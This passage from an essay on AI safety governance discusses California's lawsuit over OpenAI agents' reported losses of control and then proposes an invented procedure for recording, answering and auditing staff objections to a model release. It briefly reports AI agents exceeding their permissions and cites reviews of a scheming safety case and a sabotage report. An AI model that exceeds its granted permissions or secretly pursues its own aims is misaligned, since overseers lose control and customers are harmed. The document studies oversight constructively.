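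These allegations are untested. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the 80 known incidents Bonta refers to are losses of control that OpenAI itself reported to the state, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

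Before suing, Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information. The Los Angeles Times dates it to September and IBTimes UK to October. His office says the company has not answered detailed questions about the incidents, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Information provided under such a subpoena goes to the state's lawyers and does not automatically become public.

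If a lawsuit survives early challenges, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Documents that lawyers attach to their arguments or show at trial usually become public unless a judge seals them. In Musk's lawsuit, lawyers questioned Sutskever page by page about a memo he had written and hidden from Altman two years earlier, in 2023.

Recorded dissent would be valuable evidence because Bonta claims that OpenAI acted knowingly. For example, if an engineer warned in a June memo that the test environment was insecure and managers ignored her, the memo would help the state show that they knew about the danger. It would help OpenAI if they fixed the fault. The state has also named the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant, so its lawyers could ask what the Foundation's SSC learned about the agents and when.

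Such a memo could stay private if OpenAI withheld it as confidential legal advice, the judge restricted access to commercially sensitive papers, or the parties settled before trial. Managers who expect lawsuits may also discourage staff from writing objections down, or send written objections through lawyers to claim confidentiality.

The civil penalty alone may not deter OpenAI. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both OpenAI companies, the total would be $400,000. Counting violations another way, such as by the number of misled customers, could produce a far larger sum. Bonta is also asking the judge to order changes to OpenAI's testing and make it give up profits, either of which could cost much more.

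### How the choice of cases distorts the evidence

The way each dispute became public affects which kind of dispute the public hears about.

| How it became public | Examples | What this route favours |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | GPT-4 Turbo, Sutskever's memo, Meta's chatbots | Conflicts in which somebody has a legal claim |
| Leaks to reporters | Adult mode | Objections whose supporters are angry or worried enough to talk |
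| Former employees | The test in India, the three dismissals | Relationships that ended badly |
| Documents a company released or allowed | GPT-6 Astra, METR's reviews | Disagreements the company can tolerate |

Leaks could make leaders seem to override objections far more often than they do. Suppose, as an invented example, that advisers at a company raise 40 serious objections, and the leader changes the plan in response to 30 and overrides ten. Each success has a 1 per cent chance of leaking, because advisers who got their way have little reason to call a reporter, while each override has a 30 per cent chance. On average, the public would hear about 0.3 successes and three overrides. Overrides would make up 91 per cent of the known cases, although the leader overrode only 25 per cent of the objections.

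Published reviews, on the other hand, may understate conflict, because a company with a veto over publication can allow mild criticism and block criticism that would embarrass it. METR's polite disagreement with Anthropic may therefore be friendlier than a typical dispute there.

OpenAI's prominence in these cases does not show that it treats objectors worse than its rivals do. A failed attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive, a lawsuit from a wealthy co-founder and an unusually public security failure each produced witnesses or documents. A competitor with no known disputes may handle objections well, or its employees may be too frightened to object.

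## A procedure for recording and escalating an objection to a model release

An invented example shows how a company could combine the better parts of these procedures. The company has built a software agent that can work on a customer's computers for up to three days without supervision. Its chief executive, Marsh, wants to sell it to all business customers from Monday 15 March. A nine-member safety committee advises her, but she decides. Two members think the company should wait: Lindqvist, who designs the tests, and Okafor, who handles security incidents. A separate board committee can stop or restrict any release.

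| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Marsh writes down what she wants |
| 3 March | The nine members send in written positions |
| 4 March | The committee meets |
| 5 March | The objectors file their objections and correct the minutes |
| 9 March | Marsh answers, signs any override, and the board committee receives the file |
| 12 March | Last day for the board committee to act before the release |
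| 15 March | Planned release |
| September | An auditor reviews the decision |

### Who sits on the committee

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that other high-risk industries separate the people who assess a risk from those who decide whether to take it. In the example, none of the nine members takes part in Marsh's decision, and the board committee decides which of them keep their seats. The members still work alongside the engineers. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* points out that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them.

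Two seats go to people who have worked on aircraft or reactor safety. David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and resigned in autumn 2026, wrote that as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there with such experience (thezvi, *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). This is one person's account, but Joshua Achiam, who still works at OpenAI, called the core of Robinson's criticism correct.

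### Before the meeting

In a two-sentence note dated 1 March, Marsh wrote that she wants to release the agent to all business customers on 15 March, with jobs of up to three days, and that she regards the date as firm. Without a dated note, nobody could later tell whether an objection changed her position.

The company has to choose whether to circulate the note or seal it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) recommends that reviewers form their own view of the risks before reading the developer's. The paper examines Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Its recommendation is advice from one project, not an experimental result, but the setting is close to a release committee's. The secretary therefore seals Marsh's note until the committee members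 have submitted their positions. Sealing achieves little if she has already announced the plan publicly, as Altman did with adult mode.

Each member then writes a position before talking to the others. Barrett's team worked in the same order to avoid groupthink. The hidden-profile experiments also suggest that a committee should find out early whether it really agrees, though their groups had three members and no leader. No one is assigned to oppose the release, because in laboratory studies assigned critics helped their groups less than people who really disagreed.

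On the form, each member gives a percentage chance that a three-day job goes beyond the customer's permissions, because on a coarse scale like the one METR criticised in Anthropic's staff survey, all nine members might give the same answer. In the example, Lindqvist writes 10 per cent and Okafor writes 5. A third member writes 4 but still supports the release, and a yes-or-no vote would have hidden that estimate.

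Knowing who wrote each position helps Marsh judge what that member is in a position to know, but anonymity protects people whose careers depend on her. The students in Fehrler and Hughes's experiment became less honest when the person who set their rewards could read their chats, which is a reason to hide names from Marsh at this stage. However, the students had no leader, and Marsh could probably guess which specialist wrote what. As a compromise, the secretary shows her the positions without names and keeps the names on file. A member who later makes a formal objection signs it.

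### What the objection contains

An objection states a claim, the evidence for it and what would make the objector withdraw it. Lindqvist's claim is that the company's tests reveal little about long jobs. The testers ran 200 jobs of four hours each, and the agent stayed within its permissions every time. But if the true rate of violations were 1.5 per cent per job, 200 clean results in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. A three-day job lasts as long as 18 of the test jobs. If each stretch carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one violation would be

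1 − (1 − 0.015)^18 ≈ 0.24

Lindqvist objects that the tests cannot rule out a quarter of long jobs going wrong, although she does not expect that many to. She will withdraw her objection if the agent completes 150 three-day jobs without a violation, which would lower the upper limit on the violation rate to about 2 per cent. Okafor objects that customers can switch off the agent's activity log. He will withdraw his objection if the company makes the log compulsory.

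Barrett's team linked each doubt to the step it threatened in DeepMind's argument. One step was the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers cited the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 as a counterexample, because one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers though no one had hidden anything. A manager can answer an objection that specific. The reviewers also recommend that a developer state what behaviour would invalidate its safety case. Under the withdrawal condition, the objector likewise states what would invalidate the objection.

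A demand for evidence can also silence people. Roger Boisjoly could not quantify the danger to Challenger's seals, and the launch went ahead. The procedure should therefore accept "Nobody has tested this" as a valid claim and make running the missing test the condition for withdrawing the objection.

### Minutes, answer and override

Seven members support the release on 4 March and two oppose it. The secretary writes a page of minutes with names, attaches both objections unedited, and gives the objectors a day to correct any errors about them in the minutes. The summary of the 1977 NATO meeting shows what a leader can miss without this check, and NASA's joint memorandum provides a similar check. These examples support using such checks to get an accurate record, but they don't show that the checks change decisions.

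A full transcript would preserve more, but newer members of the Federal Reserve's committee argued less with the chairman once they knew the transcripts would be published. The comparison is imperfect because that committee votes and Marsh's only advises. Short minutes are still safer, provided nobody can quietly rewrite them. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February and March versions of Anthropic's sabotage report, with an appendix listing the differences between the reviews. If Lindqvist revises her objection, the file should likewise contain both versions.

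Marsh has until 9 March to answer. She accepts Okafor's condition and makes the log compulsory, but rejects Lindqvist's because she expects few customers to run jobs longer than a day and the extra tests would take ten days. She also has to estimate the remaining risk and explain why she accepts it. DeepMind had listed possible objections to its own safety case and called them important, but Barrett and colleagues found that it neither quantified the risks nor explained why they were acceptable. Marsh has no common standard to cite. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists consistent criteria for acceptable risk as an unsolved problem in the field.

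If Marsh misses the deadline, the release waits until she answers. OpenAI already pauses by default for some monitoring alerts. When its systems flag a likely violation of a critical security boundary, teams are supposed to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. A colleague's argument takes longer to assess than an alert, so a deadline of days makes more sense here.

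Marsh then signs an override of Lindqvist's objection, much as a British minister signs a written direction. The company could instead give advisers a veto. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's 2023 rules, proposes requiring four groups to approve a risky release and argues that this would have prevented the Challenger launch. That is doubtful, because Thiokol in effect had a veto and gave it up under pressure. A signature alone may also change nothing, since NASA's administrator launched STS-121 despite two written refusals.

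### Notice to the board committee

The secretary sends the board committee the complete file as soon as Marsh signs. Most developers would first have to create this committee. Of the 12 developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, only OpenAI and Naver scored above 25 per cent for having a board risk committee with explicit responsibility for AI safety.

Routine reporting is a weaker safeguard than automatic notice. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* promised the company's board committee regular reports on technical assessments, but such reports can leave out an override or arrive after the release. The power to ask for more information may go unused, as when Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust did not request an outside review of the August 2026 risk report.

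The release cannot happen until the board committee has had the file for three full working days. The evidence for requiring a delay comes mainly from government, where Ball's first memorandum reached Johnson only after he had authorised the bombing it opposed. Three days are enough time to postpone or restrict a release, but not to conduct a new investigation. Barrett's team needed about four person-months for one round of review. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) estimate in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that even a rapid audit would take six to eight weeks.

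An outside recipient would be more independent than a board committee, but would need access to trade secrets and might have no power to stop the release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information. In the example, the file therefore goes to the board committee for action, and an outside auditor can read it later on terms that Marsh cannot change after an objection.

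On 12 March, the board committee allows the release but limits jobs to four hours until the company has run Lindqvist's tests. Her objection has constrained Marsh, who wanted three-day jobs from the start. Okafor's objection has also constrained Marsh if Marsh would not have made the log compulsory without it.

### The later review

The company runs the 150 long jobs, and the agent exceeds its permissions in four of them, or 2.7 per cent. Engineers fix the fault, and the board committee lifts the limit in May.

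In September, an internal auditor who had no part in the decision reviews it. Lindqvist was right that the short tests had missed a real problem, although her estimate of 10 per cent was too high. The auditor also checks Marsh's reasoning and finds that a third of customers had asked for jobs longer than a day. The auditor should judge both Lindqvist's and Marsh's reasoning by what people could have known in March. If the board committee had imposed no limit and nothing had gone wrong, that would not have shown that Lindqvist's objection was mistaken.

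Gomez and colleagues propose that internal auditors report directly to the board and examine release decisions, escalation and overrides. They expect these audits to be cheap and cause little disruption, because auditors mostly read documents and interview people. Their evidence comes largely from auditing practice in other industries, and they acknowledge the method's main weakness, which is that documented procedures may not be followed. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had documented risk procedures before its 2017 data breach but had left known flaws unpatched. Marsh's auditor should therefore check both that somebody ordered the four-hour limit and that it was in force. Few developers describe anything like these audits, and seven of the 12 assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored zero on internal audit.

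### Costs of the procedure

People will speak more carefully if their words go on file. The company can reduce this effect by recording positions, objections and answers but not the conversation. Marsh's presence in the room can still make them guarded, which is one reason for the board committee to control reappointments.

Some members will object mainly to protect themselves, and Marsh may stop reading objections if nearly every release draws one. The withdrawal condition makes an empty objection harder to write, because the company might meet the condition. But the company should not punish objections that turn out to be wrong, or members with honest doubts will keep quiet too.

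Executives may also move decisions to unrecorded meetings. To make this harder, the company can require engineers to get a file number from the secretary before they release a model, and the auditor can compare the list of releases with the list of files. Gomez and colleagues say that events such as a deployment without the required safety approval should prompt an unscheduled audit. Marsh could still divide a large release into five updates, each too small to go to the committee. thezvi argues that people determined to get round a rule will manage it unless the company has a strong safety culture, and this applies to this procedure too.

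Lawyers may not want objections written down, because a customer suing over damage could use Lindqvist's objection as evidence. Marsh's reasons and the board committee's limit are in the same file and would help the company defend itself. Such a file is a greater legal risk for a company that overrides objections without good reasons, and that risk might restrain the company. This argument is based on incentives, not on the results of past lawsuits.

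More readers also mean more chances of a leak. The secretary can put details useful to an attacker in an annex with fewer readers and keep a list of everyone allowed to see the file. The list protects objectors too. The researchers OpenAI dismissed say they dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Written permission for each contact might have settled part of their dispute with the company.

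The procedure itself causes no delay in the example because it fits into the two weeks before the planned release date. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so two weeks is about an eighth of the interval. The procedure would be too slow for an urgent security fix, so Marsh should be able to release one immediately and send the board committee the file afterwards.

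### Reading a year's figures

Suppose that over the next year the company makes 40 release decisions, including large updates.

| What the company counts | Number | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Release decisions | 40 | Did any release bypass the committee? |
| Decisions with a recorded objection | 12 | Did anyone have doubts about the other 28? |
| Plans Marsh changed after an objection | 5 | Would she have changed them anyway? |
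| Overrides Marsh signed | 7 | Did her answers deal with the objections? |
| Overrides the board committee altered | 1 | Did it have time to consider the other six? |

Marsh changed five of the 12 plans, or 42 per cent, but that figure may include changes she would have made without an objection, and it omits the plan that the board committee altered. If two of the five products were running late and their plans would have changed anyway, objections constrained her in the other three cases and in the committee's one, or four of the 12.

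The table also omits plans that Marsh dropped after a private warning. If there were ten of these, she gave way in 15 cases out of 22, or 68 per cent. The company can count these plans only if the secretary logs proposals from the first draft, before anyone decides whether to take them to the committee.

Twelve outcomes are also too few to estimate precisely how often plans change. If the outcomes were independent, five changed plans would be consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about 15 to 72 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. A fall from five to three the following year would be little evidence that Marsh had become more stubborn.

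Not every override is a failure, since Marsh may have had the better argument. If the board gave her a target of fewer overrides, she could meet it most easily by discouraging objections.

The company could publish the totals without naming anyone. After the three dismissals, OpenAI said that its internal safety debates were "often spirited and highly critical" (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). Paul Christiano, on joining the OpenAI Foundation's board, said the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results" (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). Yearly totals checked by an outside auditor would give outsiders some way to test claims like OpenAI's.

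### When nobody objects

Now suppose that the following year has another 40 decisions and no objections. If each decision still had an independent 30 per cent chance of drawing an objection, the probability of getting none would be 0.7^40, or less than one in a million, so something has almost certainly changed. At a company with only five releases a year, the probability would be 0.7^5, or 17 per cent, so a year without objections would be very weak evidence of a change.

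| Possible reason for zero objections | What the auditor would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Members agree with the releases | Low estimates of risk in both signed and anonymous answers |
| Members are afraid | Higher estimates in anonymous answers, and departing staff who describe doubts they never filed |
| Marsh drops risky plans in advance | More withdrawn proposals, and early drafts that are riskier than the final plans |
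| Decisions have moved elsewhere | Releases without a file, or fewer important decisions on the committee's agenda |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. To check whether members are afraid to object, the auditor can ask all nine to estimate the risk twice, once with names and once anonymously. If the signed estimates average 1 per cent and the anonymous ones 6 per cent, members are understating the risk when they are named. The auditor should also compare what happened to past objectors when their terms ended with what happened to other members. Under the EU's code of practice, as ASIS International notes, a healthy risk culture includes reporting channels that staff use, so an unused channel is a reason to investigate.

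If signed and anonymous estimates are both low, the members probably agree, but they may all have missed the same problem. The auditor can test for this by giving a few of the year's files to reviewers outside the company and seeing whether they raise doubts that none of the nine members had.
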